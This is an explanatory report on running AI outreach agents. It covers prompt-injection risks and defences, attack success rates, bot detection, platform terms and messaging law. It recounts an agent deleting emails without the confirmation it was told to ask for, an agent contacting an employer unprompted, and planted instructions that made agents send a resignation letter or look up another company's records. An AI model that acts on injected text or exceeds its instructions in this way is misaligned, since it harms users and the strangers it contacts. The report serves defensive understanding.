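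Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, reported such a case in February 2026. She had told an OpenClaw agent connected to her email to ask for confirmation before acting. It had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on her real inbox it began deleting emails without asking (Goldman, 2026, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*). Yue said this happened because her real inbox was much larger and "triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her original instruction (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*).

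The evidence comes mainly from Yue's own posts, and accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Wang and colleagues report that it deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails. Compaction is a plausible cause but may not be the whole explanation. Yue had removed the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but acknowledged that she might have missed something.

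The problem matters particularly in outreach because a small rehearsal may never trigger it. Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and the agent uses 4,000 on each specialist. A rehearsal with ten people would use a fifth of the window. With 200 people, the harness would have to summarise after about every 50 people, or three times before the job is done. If the organiser's rule had a 90% chance of surviving each summary, it would have about a 73% chance of surviving all three.

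Zhang and colleagues' test provides little evidence about whether summarising the history leads agents to overreach. Agents overreached about as often in the one harness that never summarised as in the other two, but each run was limited to 35 turns and about five minutes, so there was seldom much history to summarise.

Important limits are safer kept outside the conversation. The harness can add the organiser's rules to every request it sends to the model, so they aren't lost if a summary omits them. It can also block forbidden actions, which guards against the model breaking a rule even when the rule is in the request.

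Yue also could not stop the agent from her phone, and had to run to the computer where it was working. If an outreach agent sent an invitation every five seconds and the organiser took two minutes to reach the computer, another 24 specialists would receive one. The organiser should find out how to stop the agent, and test that the method works from a phone, before the agent sends the first invitation.

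## Instructions hidden in incoming mail and web pages

The agent wrote to Anna Berg's employer without any outsider prompting it, but outsiders can also steer an agent on purpose by placing instructions in an email or web page that it will read while doing something else. Prompt injection occurs when the agent mistakes this text for an instruction from its user. The newest models resist most known attacks, and the safeguards around them stop some of the rest, but developers can't guarantee that an agent will never follow an outsider's instructions.

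### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

The harness gives the model the organiser's instructions and whatever the agent has just read as one sequence of text. If Jonas Lind answers his invitation, his email joins the same sequence as the organiser's request to sort the replies and answer simple questions. The harness can label the email as coming from outside, but the model processes the label as more text. Because developers have trained the model to follow instructions, it may follow one in Lind's email.

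Databases once had a similar problem, because text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, but language models have no such separation.

The agent can't ignore every request in incoming mail, either. Lind might ask for the programme, which the organiser would certainly want the agent to send, or ask the organiser to copy in his assistant. The agent therefore has to judge which of a stranger's requests the organiser would approve of, and an attacker can make a harmful request look routine.

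### Why outreach is exposed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An outreach agent does both, and it also reads text written by hundreds of strangers. While gathering facts, it opens profiles and personal pages whose owners can write anything. Later it reads the replies and any other mail sent to the organiser. An attacker doesn't need to know about the workshop, because they can send the same hostile email to thousands of inboxes.

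A web page can also contain text that its owner never wrote. Third parties, such as advertisers and embedded services, appear on 92% of pages, according to *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026). Iqbal also cites cases in which hidden instructions in Reddit posts led agents in public use to leak one-time login codes and card numbers.

An agent following injected instructions could forward private text from the organiser's mailbox, or write to the organiser's contacts, who would have little reason to doubt a message from that account. It could also change the recipient of a legitimate message, so that the guest list goes to a stranger. The mail service probably wouldn't flag any of this, because the agent would be using permissions the organiser had granted.

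In a test, the security company Reco planted an instruction in a sales lead's record on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. While preparing a follow-up, the agent obeyed the instruction and looked up a different company's deals, even though its standing instructions were to treat the contents of records as information and never as commands. The look-up alone revealed nothing to outsiders, but the agent could have included what it found in the follow-up.

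Browser agents can also bypass the same-origin policy, the rule that normally stops one website from reading another's data. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. In four of them, hostile text on one page could get the agent to read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). The policy restricts the code on a page, but the agent can open both sites as the user does. Hostile text on a specialist's personal page could therefore get the agent to read the organiser's webmail if it has been left logged in.

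### OpenAI's planted email

OpenAI found an attack of this kind in its own product. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 22 December 2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacking model proposed a hostile text, and a simulator predicted how the agent would respond. The attacking model then received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions and revised the text. It repeated this process several times before settling on a final version.

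One of its attacks was an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email while doing so, sent the resignation letter and never wrote the reply.

The user had asked only for a draft and had not mentioned the hostile email. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agent asked for confirmation before it sent the letter. The same kind of attack could work on an organiser who asks an agent to summarise the day's replies.

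OpenAI's attacker could see the agent's full reasoning, an advantage that outside criminals lack. The company used the attacks it found to train a more resistant version of the agent, which it had already released to all Atlas users. OpenAI's test is good evidence that a planted email could make a commercial agent send an unwanted message, but it doesn't show how often this would happen, because the company published no success rate. OpenAI says prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

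### Success rates in Anthropic's browser test

Anthropic publishes attack success rates for browser agents. It tested Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, in 110 environments that the model had never seen in training. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Each environment ensured that the agent would encounter the attack, and a program checked whether the attack succeeded. Anthropic ran every attack ten times per model.

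| Model | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards off | Environments with at least one success, safeguards off | Attempts that succeeded, auto mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Auto mode filters incoming text and checks outgoing actions. The tests used the harness of Claude Cowork, a product whose incoming filter is always on, so the rates in the second column don't apply to its users.

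The zeros are encouraging but don't prove the agent is immune. Even if the 110 environments were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.7%. Real attackers could also adapt their attacks to auto mode, whereas the testers wrote theirs for an older model.

Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1, 21 came in attempts that an older Claude model took over. Anthropic's system passes a request to an older model when another safety filter flags it as possibly concerning hacking or biology, which happened in about 16% of attempts. By these figures, attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of those attempts and 0.9% of the rest. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the attacks that triggered the filter may have been harder to resist. Still, an organiser who chooses Fable 5.1 may have some requests handled by an older model.

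These predate Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that model's system card, which has a section on prompt injection.

### Why rates from different companies aren't comparable

*FrontierBreach*, from the AI security vendor PromptArmor, tests current models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by adding attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. With five attempts, attacks succeeded in 4.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are three to four percentage points, so the order of these three is uncertain. The improvement since GPT-5.6 Sol, against which attacks succeeded in 33.3% of cases, is much clearer.

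The security firm Gray Swan maintains a set of attacks that people devised in public competitions. Anthropic reports that these had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts, compared with 9.2% against the most resistant rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude models did best in Anthropic's published results, whereas Google's newer models did best in PromptArmor's. Neither test focuses on browsers.

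Results for a single model show how much depends on the test:

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test, auto mode on | Share of attempts that succeed | 0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, safeguards off | Share of attempts that succeed | 2.1% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, when Anthropic released Opus 5 | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, September version | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 4.8% |
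| PromptArmor's office tasks | Success rate with five attempts | 10.0% |
| Gray Swan's strongest coding attacker, no injection filter | Share of attempts that succeed | 90.9% |

The 2.0% comes from the original Opus 5 system card, as The Decoder reported. By September, Anthropic had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its results, and the rate for the same model had more than doubled. The 90.9% came from an attacking program that had trained on the same scenarios used in the test, which Anthropic considers much more favorable to the attacker than real conditions.

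The protections in place also vary between tests. Gray Swan tested Claude without its defences against injection, but tested rival models through their public services, which may have had some. Tests can differ in what counts as a successful attack, and making an agent open the wrong page is easier than making it send private mail. Most developers publish too little for a buyer to settle the question by looking up each product. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they examined.

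### A small rate over many messages

Anthropic once reported an attack success rate of about 1% for its browser extension, against an attacker that combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk, and the risk grows with repeated exposure. If each hostile message has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

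The 100 messages in this calculation are all hostile. If the organiser gets 40 replies and only one contains an attack, the risk is 1%. A company whose agents read mail for thousands of employees could reach 100 hostile messages fairly quickly.

Attempts aren't fully independent, however. If they were, a 2.64% attack success rate against Fable 5.1 in the browser test would have led to at least one success in about 26 of the 110 environments. Attacks succeeded in only ten, because a few worked repeatedly and most never worked. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed the same pattern in a test of operating a computer by sight. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% after 20 attempts, but it was only 78.6% after 200, and 57.1% with safeguards.

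An organiser who receives 100 copies of one hostile email therefore faces less than a 63% risk, because an agent that resists the first copy will probably resist the others. But an attacker whose text works once has reason to send it again, because it will probably work on many other people who use the same model and harness.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to ignore hostile instructions, as OpenAI did with the attacks on Atlas. This protects every user without any effort from them, but developers have to keep finding new attacks, and an organiser can't easily check how well the training has worked.

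An input filter inspects each email or page before the model acts on it. Anthropic's filter reduced the strongest coding attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.9% to 12.8%. It made no difference in a test of operating desktop programs, where only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded.

Filters can also flag harmless mail. A reply such as "please send the details to my assistant and delete my old address" contains instructions from a stranger, but the agent should probably follow them. If a filter wrongly held back 5% of replies, the organiser with 40 replies could easily check the two held back, but a company with 40,000 would have 2,000 to check.

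### Separating reading from acting

Some defences mark text that comes from outside. Microsoft, for example, uses a technique called spotlighting to help the model distinguish untrusted text from trusted text. The model must still treat them differently, and the agent in Reco's test failed to do so despite clear instructions.

A stricter design keeps the stranger's words away from any model that can send email. One model, with no tools, could read Lind's reply and choose from a fixed list: accepts, declines, asks for the programme, wants no more messages, or other. A second model, which can send email, would see only that choice. A hostile reply could still cause the wrong choice, so Lind might get a programme he didn't ask for, but it couldn't make the second model forward the organiser's mail. But many real replies don't fit the list. If Lind says he'll come only if he can speak on the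 first day, the organiser has to answer him personally.

The harness can also limit what the agent may do after it reads outside text. For example, it could let the agent reply only to the sender, and block searches of the rest of the mailbox until that reply is finished. Under these limits, the agent would have to ask before copying in Lind's assistant.

OpenAI advises people to keep the agent logged out whenever a task doesn't need their accounts. The organiser could do this while the agent gathers facts from public pages, by giving it a separate browser with no access to the mailbox. But the agent has to be logged in to message the 60 specialists on the networking site. OpenAI also recommends narrow requests, because broad ones such as "take whatever action is needed" make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

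### Using the browser's own rules

Iqbal's paper, from October 2026, proposes enforcing such limits for every element on a web page. In a browser, an element's type determines what it can do. A link can open a page and a form can submit data, but a paragraph can do neither, whatever its text says. An agent loses this distinction when it reads the whole page as text or as a picture, so the text of a paragraph can lead it to press a button somewhere else.

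Iqbal's system, INTACT, restores the distinction in three steps. It first records who created or changed each element, which browsers don't do reliably. When an advertiser's script adds text to a page, the browser normally treats the text as the site's own. Across 1,270 real pages, this standard method wrongly credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site.

INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, with a log of the steps planned so far but without the text of any other element. Hostile text in an advertisement can therefore influence only what the agent does with that advertisement. Finally, the harness rejects any action that the element doesn't support, and asks the user before the agent acts on third-party content.

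Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with added attacks. It let through 12.8% of the attacks, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that INTACT let through could succeed only if the user approved a consent request. Showing the model so little at once disrupted 3.7% of tasks and slowed the agent, though Iqbal expects that processing elements in parallel would recover most of the lost time.

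These are strong results for a method that assumes the model is easy to fool. Other methods depend more on correct labels. Iqbal notes that in one of them, a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

The method fits outreach less well than shopping or booking. INTACT trusts whatever a site's own servers deliver, presumably including profiles written by a networking site's members. Showing elements separately should still stop a profile's text from directing a click elsewhere. But an agent writing a personal invitation has to carry facts from the profile into the message box, and INTACT cuts this kind of connection. The paper also leaves out attacks that span several pages, though an outreach agent may read a specialist's page hours before writing to them.

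### Confirmation before sending

Asking the user before each send can stop an attack that has already worked on the model, but only if the user reads the request, and people often don't. Users approve 93% of the permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, according to a company write-up cited by Penligent, a security vendor. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but a person who has clicked "Allow" 50 times in a row may not read the next one closely.

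A confirmation is more useful if it highlights what an attack would have to change. The harness could give no warning about an expected reply to Lind, but warn when a message is going to an address outside the guest list or quotes an email from someone else. It should take the address and text from the send request, because an injected agent might describe the message misleadingly. If the organiser approves the message, the harness should send exactly that version, so that nothing the agent reads afterwards can alter it.

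## Platform bans and the law on automated messages

By connecting an account, the organiser gives the agent permission to use it. The site that runs the account can still forbid automated messages, and marketing law can still forbid the invitation. LinkedIn bans members from sending automated messages, so the organiser should send any invitations there by hand. The 140 emails are easier, but the legal conditions for sending them depend on what the organiser is promoting, where each specialist lives and whose email account receives the message.

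### How sites recognise agents

A site can recognize an agent most easily if the agent identifies itself. A browser sends a short line of text called a user-agent string with every request, and this can name the agent. Some companies also publish the network addresses their agents use. Under Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, the agent signs part of each request with a cryptographic key, which makes its identity much harder to fake. A site that receives a valid signature can admit the agent or turn it away. All of these methods are voluntary, and many agents don't use them.

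Sites therefore look for other evidence. One kind is the browser fingerprint, which combines details such as screen size, installed fonts, time zone and type of computer. Another is behaviour, including how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. A site can also count the messages an account sends. If the organiser's account normally sends three a week and then sends 60 similar ones in an hour, the site can restrict it without establishing whether an agent typed them.

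Many sites respond to suspicious activity with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Language models can now solve some of these puzzles, so passing one is weak evidence that the visitor is human. Anti-bot checks still stopped many agents in ClawBench. An outreach agent that meets a CAPTCHA should hand over to the organiser, because the test is meant to confirm that a person is present.

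Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, measured how much a website can learn about a visitor from the browser and from behaviour. They built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop and post in a forum. Seven browser agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each completed 1,000 sessions. The researchers also recorded 546 sessions of 56 students using their own computers. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions and tested whether it could identify the source of each remaining session.

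| Evidence the classifier used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Browser fingerprint | 0.82 |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | 0.9994 |
| Both | 1.0000 |

The F1 score combines how often the classifier's labels are correct with what share of each group's sessions it finds, and 1 is perfect. Fingerprints did worse because they mostly describe the computer, so three agents sometimes had identical fingerprints when they ran on the same machine.

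Behaviour differed much more. Several agents pasted text or filled a whole field at once, and those that pressed individual keys typically left less than 10 milliseconds between keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly. Some agents also jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. In a separate comparison, the classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection detected only one.

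Despite the perfect score, a real site trying to identify agents might still mistake some people for them. If the test set contained a fifth of the human sessions, it had about 109. Even with no errors in 109 independent sessions, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%, or 27,000 visits a day on a site with a million daily human visits. The students were also a narrow group doing set tasks. An organiser who writes an invitation in a word processor and pastes it into 60 message boxes would share one of the agents' most distinctive traits.

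### What LinkedIn allows

The *LinkedIn User Agreement* dated 3 November 2025 forbids members to use bots or other automated methods to access the service, add or download contacts, or send messages. This is according to the copy held by ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, which last captured the agreement on 21 October 2026.

LinkedIn's agreement prohibits automated data collection as well as automated sending, so an agent that opens 60 profiles to research the specialists would appear to break it before drafting any messages. It also requires members to use only the interfaces LinkedIn provides to reach the service, which seems to rule out calling the site's internal interface, as Unbrowse does.

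Human approval doesn't obviously solve the problem, because the ban covers how the site is accessed. An agent that fills in a message is still operating the site, even if the organiser clicks Send. It would be safer for the agent to write the 60 drafts in a separate document, using information from outside the site, and for the organiser to open each profile and send the message. At two minutes each, this would take two hours.

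Members who break these rules risk losing their account and possibly facing legal action, according to ConductAtlas (2026). An organiser may have spent ten years building up the contacts in an established account, which is a lot to risk for one workshop.

According to Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn Battles Online Scrapers in Perpetual Struggle Over Data*, LinkedIn sued ProAPIs, whose customers allegedly paid up to $15,000 a month for data scraped from the site. LinkedIn argued that scraping forced it to spend more on staff and servers, and that others could use the data for spam or scams. The lawsuit is evidence that LinkedIn pursues large commercial scrapers, but it is weak evidence of how likely LinkedIn is to notice a member who sends 60 automated invitations, or of what it would do about them.

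An earlier LinkedIn case shows why the user agreement matters even if automation isn't hacking. In 2022, a federal appeals court let the data company hiQ Labs continue scraping public profiles during its lawsuit with LinkedIn, because the court found serious doubt about whether the US anti-hacking law covered public pages. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

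### Gmail's limits on bulk senders

Mailbox providers decide which emails to deliver, though no single company can ban agents from email as a whole. Google's sender rules apply to messages sent to personal Gmail accounts, whether a person, a script or an agent sends them. The strictest rules cover bulk senders, which Google defines as those sending close to 5,000 messages or more to these accounts within 24 hours. All messages from the same main domain count towards the total.

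Bulk senders must pass three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which help confirm that a message comes from the domain in its sender address. They should keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Senders who break these rules risk having their mail rejected or sent to the spam folder.

Marketing messages from bulk senders also need one-click unsubscribe. The sender puts a web address in a part of the email that recipients don't normally see, and Gmail can then display an unsubscribe button. When the recipient clicks it, Gmail sends a request to that address, and the sender must remove the person within 48 hours without making them log in or confirm. The email must also contain a visible unsubscribe link.

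The organiser's 140 emails are too few to count as bulk sending, unless the employer already sends thousands of messages a day from the same domain. The basic requirements still apply, including authentication and the 0.3% complaint limit. A single complaint can break that limit in a small mailing. If all 140 emails went to personal Gmail accounts and one person reported spam, the rate would be 0.7%. One complaint is unlikely to ruin a domain's reputation, but sending small, unwelcome campaigns every day might.

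A specialist who uses the unsubscribe button doesn't send a reply, so the agent has to check the unsubscribe list as well as the mailbox before each reminder.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The main court case about browser agents concerns shopping, but it raises the question of whether a site can refuse an assistant that one of its users has chosen, which matters equally for messages.

Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on how to navigate the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products couldn't enter the Amazon store, and it objected again after the launch. On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer formally demanded that Perplexity stop and accused it of persistently refusing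 to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and its Californian equivalent. The trial judge indicated that it was a close call but sided with Amazon. Schwarz reports in *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* that she granted a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant while a case continues, on 9 March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

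The appeals court cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. But the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before the filing, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted as customers.

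### The user's choice and the site's choice

Perplexity argues that the assistant acts for the user, much as Apple's Safari browser does when it fills in a customer's address and payment details at checkout, and that a customer who may shop on Amazon may therefore use software to help. After the August ruling, a spokesperson promised to keep fighting for people's right "to choose whatever AI they want", as Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reported.

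Civil-liberties groups support part of this argument for a different reason. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a brief that the institute filed jointly with two branches of the American Civil Liberties Union. The groups warned that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking laws would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to study websites in the public interest.

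Amazon argues that permission from the customer doesn't replace permission from the shop. It says that food delivery apps operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part, and that shopping agents should do the same. When it sued, Amazon compared Comet's conduct to a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). It also cites security risks and worse product choices for shoppers. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta said at launch that the agent can't see passwords.

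Both companies have money at stake. Perplexity sells the assistant, and Amazon launched agents of its own in 2025. A shop that can exclude outside assistants can protect its own from competition. But even if Amazon wants to exclude Perplexity's assistant out of self-interest, its complaint that the software doesn't identify itself is reasonable. A site that can't distinguish agents from customers can't set different rules for agents or investigate one that malfunctions.

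A networking site has a somewhat stronger case than a shop for banning agents. An agent that buys the wrong kettle on Amazon mainly harms the customer who chose to use it, but one that sends a careless invitation on a networking site also inconveniences another member, who chose neither the agent nor the message. That member may value the site because it limits unsolicited messages.

### What the courts have decided

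In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026), writing for a three-judge panel, concluded that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers, as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) requires. Access means entering a computer system, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Perplexity's AI assistant couldn't have gained access either, because the law applies to people and organisations, and the assistant is a tool. The customer was therefore the one using Amazon's computers.

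The panel was also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly. When such a law is truly ambiguous, courts interpret it in the defendant's favour. If a customer's use of Comet counted as unauthorised access by Perplexity, the customer might face charges for helping. Smith also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, partly because only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

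The ruling only cancelled a temporary order, based on the evidence so far, and did not decide the whole case. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a tort (a civil wrong like trespass or negligence). They added that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms its users accept. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns AI providers that the decision doesn't protect them from claims based on contract, tort or intellectual property.

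The reasoning may not extend to agents that run outside the customer's computer. Comet's browser ran on that computer, whereas each OpenAI Dot works on a separate cloud computer. The provider operates the cloud computer, which communicates directly with the site, so a court could more easily find that the provider gained access. No appeals court has decided this question, and the panel said it wasn't addressing cases in which the provider controls the assistant enough to enter the site's servers.

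An older case is closer to outreach. Power Ventures let people see their contacts from several social networks in one place. It offered rewards to users who invited others to join, and caused messages to go to their friends within Facebook. In 2016, the Ninth Circuit held Power liable under the CFAA for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had sent a letter telling it to stop, even though Power's users had consented.

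The two cases are hard to reconcile completely. The court in the Power case assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's computers and considered only whether it had permission, while the court in the Perplexity case did not address permission. It is fairly clear, though, that if a site tells the workshop organiser or the provider to stop sending automated messages, sending more becomes much riskier.

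### Which laws apply to the invitations

Most rules on unsolicited messages predate AI agents. They generally apply however the sender writes or sends a message, so an organiser who uses an agent must still follow them. The rules differ in which messages and recipients they cover.

| Law | Does it depend on the purpose of the message? | Does it depend on the recipient? |
|---|---|---|
| US CAN-SPAM Act | Yes, the main purpose must be commercial | No, it covers business addresses too |
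| UK electronic marketing rules | Yes, but marketing includes promoting a non-profit organisation's aims | Yes, individuals have more protection than companies |
| EU electronic marketing rules | Yes, they cover direct marketing | Yes, and countries set their own rules for companies |
| EU and UK data protection law | No, though people have a stronger right to object to marketing | It covers identifiable people, including at work |
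| EU AI Act, duty to disclose an AI | No | It covers people who interact directly with an AI system |

### The US CAN-SPAM Act

The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows a company to email strangers without their consent as long as it follows the Act's rules, which also apply to emails sent to people at work. The main requirements apply to messages whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service.

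The organiser therefore has to consider the workshop's purpose. The invitation is probably not commercial if a public university runs the workshop free of charge, but it almost certainly is if a company charges $400 a ticket. A free workshop hosted by a firm that sells forecasting software is harder to classify, but the organiser can avoid the question by following the rules anyway.

A commercial invitation needs accurate sender details, an honest subject line and a valid postal address. It must be clear that the message is an advertisement, unless the recipient has agreed to receive it. The message must also explain how to opt out, and a working reply address is enough if the email tells people to use it. The sender has to honour an opt-out request within ten business days and can't charge a fee or demand more than an email address. A subject line such as "Re: your flood paper" would be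 a poor choice for a first message because it suggests an earlier conversation.

The Act treats a violation as aggravated if the sender used automated means to collect addresses from a website that had posted a notice against passing them on. An agent told to find 140 addresses may not check for such notices.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act along with other authorities, can seek more than $50,000 for each unlawful email. Recipients can't normally sue under the Act. Some federal trial courts in California have applied the Act to messages within social networks, so it may cover more than ordinary email.

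### UK and EU marketing rules

The UK's Privacy and Electronic CommunicationsRegulations normally require a sender to get consent before sending marketing to an email account held by an individual subscriber, a category that includes sole traders and some partnerships. They don't require consent if the account is held by a corporate subscriber, such as a limited company or a university. In either case, the sender must not hide its identity and must provide an address for opt-outs.

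Marketing has a broad meaning under the UK rules. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which has enforced them, treats promoting the aims of a charity or other non-profit as marketing. A message promoting a free public workshop could therefore fall outside CAN-SPAM and still count as marketing in the UK. A personal request to speak about a particular paper is less like marketing, especially if it isn't a disguised advertisement.

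Suppose 50 of the 140 people on the email list are in the UK. Of these, 44 have university or company addresses, and six are freelance consultants who pay for their own email accounts. If the invitation is marketing, the organiser can email the 44 without prior consent but generally needs consent from the six freelancers. One exception covers people who gave their address when buying, or negotiating to buy, something similar from the organiser, such as a ticket to last year's workshop. The organiser must have given them a chance to opt out then and must offer it again in every message.

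An agent could easily miss this distinction when it corrects an address. If Anna Berg's university address bounces and the agent finds a personal one, resending the invitation there could require consent, even though the original message did not. The harness could let the agent replace one work address with another but make it ask before using a personal one.

The ICO also treats direct messages on social media as electronic mail for these purposes. Members of a networking site usually join as individuals, so the organiser should assume the stricter rule applies to marketing sent there.

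The EU's ePrivacy Directive similarly requires prior consent for marketing emails to individuals, with an exception for existing customers. But each member country writes its own version and decides how to protect companies. Germany generally requires consent for marketing emails even between businesses. France allows them to professionals without prior consent if the subject relates to their work and they know they can object. An organiser who follows one rule for the whole EU could therefore email a specialist in Paris lawfully but break the law by sending the same email to one in Berlin.

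### Personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the similar UK version apply even if the invitation isn't marketing. An address such as anna.berg@hydrology.example is personal data because it identifies Anna Berg, even though it belongs to her employer. The agent's notes on her recent papers are personal data too. Publishing an address on a web page doesn't remove this protection. A US organiser who offers the workshop to people in the EU can also fall under the GDPR, even if the workshop is free.

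The organiser needs a legal basis for using the data. The usual one for professional invitations is legitimate interests, which requires weighing the reason for using the data against the effect on the person. Inviting a hydrologist to a flood workshop because of their published work is a fairly modest use. Having an agent look up the hydrologist's family circumstances to write a warmer message would be much harder to justify. Even when relying on legitimate interests, the organiser still needs consent where the marketing rules require it.

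People are entitled to know who is using their data, for what purpose and where it came from. An organiser who collects a person's address from a web page and uses it to contact them must provide this information no later than the first message. The organiser could write "I found your address on your institute's website" in the invitation and link to a short privacy notice. The agent has to record the source of each address during the research stage, or it may invent a source later.

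Under the GDPR, anyone can object to the use of their data for marketing, and the organiser must then stop. If Berg objects on Thursday and the agent reminds her on Monday, the reminder may still be within the ten business days that the US CAN-SPAM Act allows, but the GDPR has no such grace period. The organiser can keep her address on a list used only to prevent further messages. This is better than deleting all her data, because after a deletion the agent could find her again next month.

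### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required disclosure from companies that provide AI systems intended to interact directly with people. They must design these systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Violations can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

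The duty falls on the provider, so it isn't aimed mainly at people who use a ready-made agent. A company that builds its own outreach agent and puts it into service under its own name could become the provider. Staufer and colleagues found a widespread lack of disclosure, but their survey ended in December 2025, before the duty began.

How the rule applies to a single invitation isn't settled. If the organiser reads a draft and sends it, Jonas Lind is arguably dealing with the organiser, who used a writing tool. If the agent sends the invitation, reads Lind's reply and answers his questions about travel, he is much more clearly interacting with an AI. An invitation sent in the organiser's name from the organiser's account doesn't make it obvious that he is.

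A separate rule requires disclosure of some AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It wouldn't normally cover a private invitation, but the organiser could avoid the uncertainty by adding "My AI assistant sent this invitation and may answer your reply".

### Who answers for the message

An AI agent can't pay damages or a fine, so responsibility has to fall on a person or an organisation. It often falls on more than one, because different laws assign it differently.

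The organiser, as the user, accepted the networking site's terms and risks losing the account if an agent breaks them. The organiser can't excuse a breach by saying that the agent chose the method. California law likewise explicitly bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That rule took effect on 1 January 2026, and the person suing must still prove the rest of the case.

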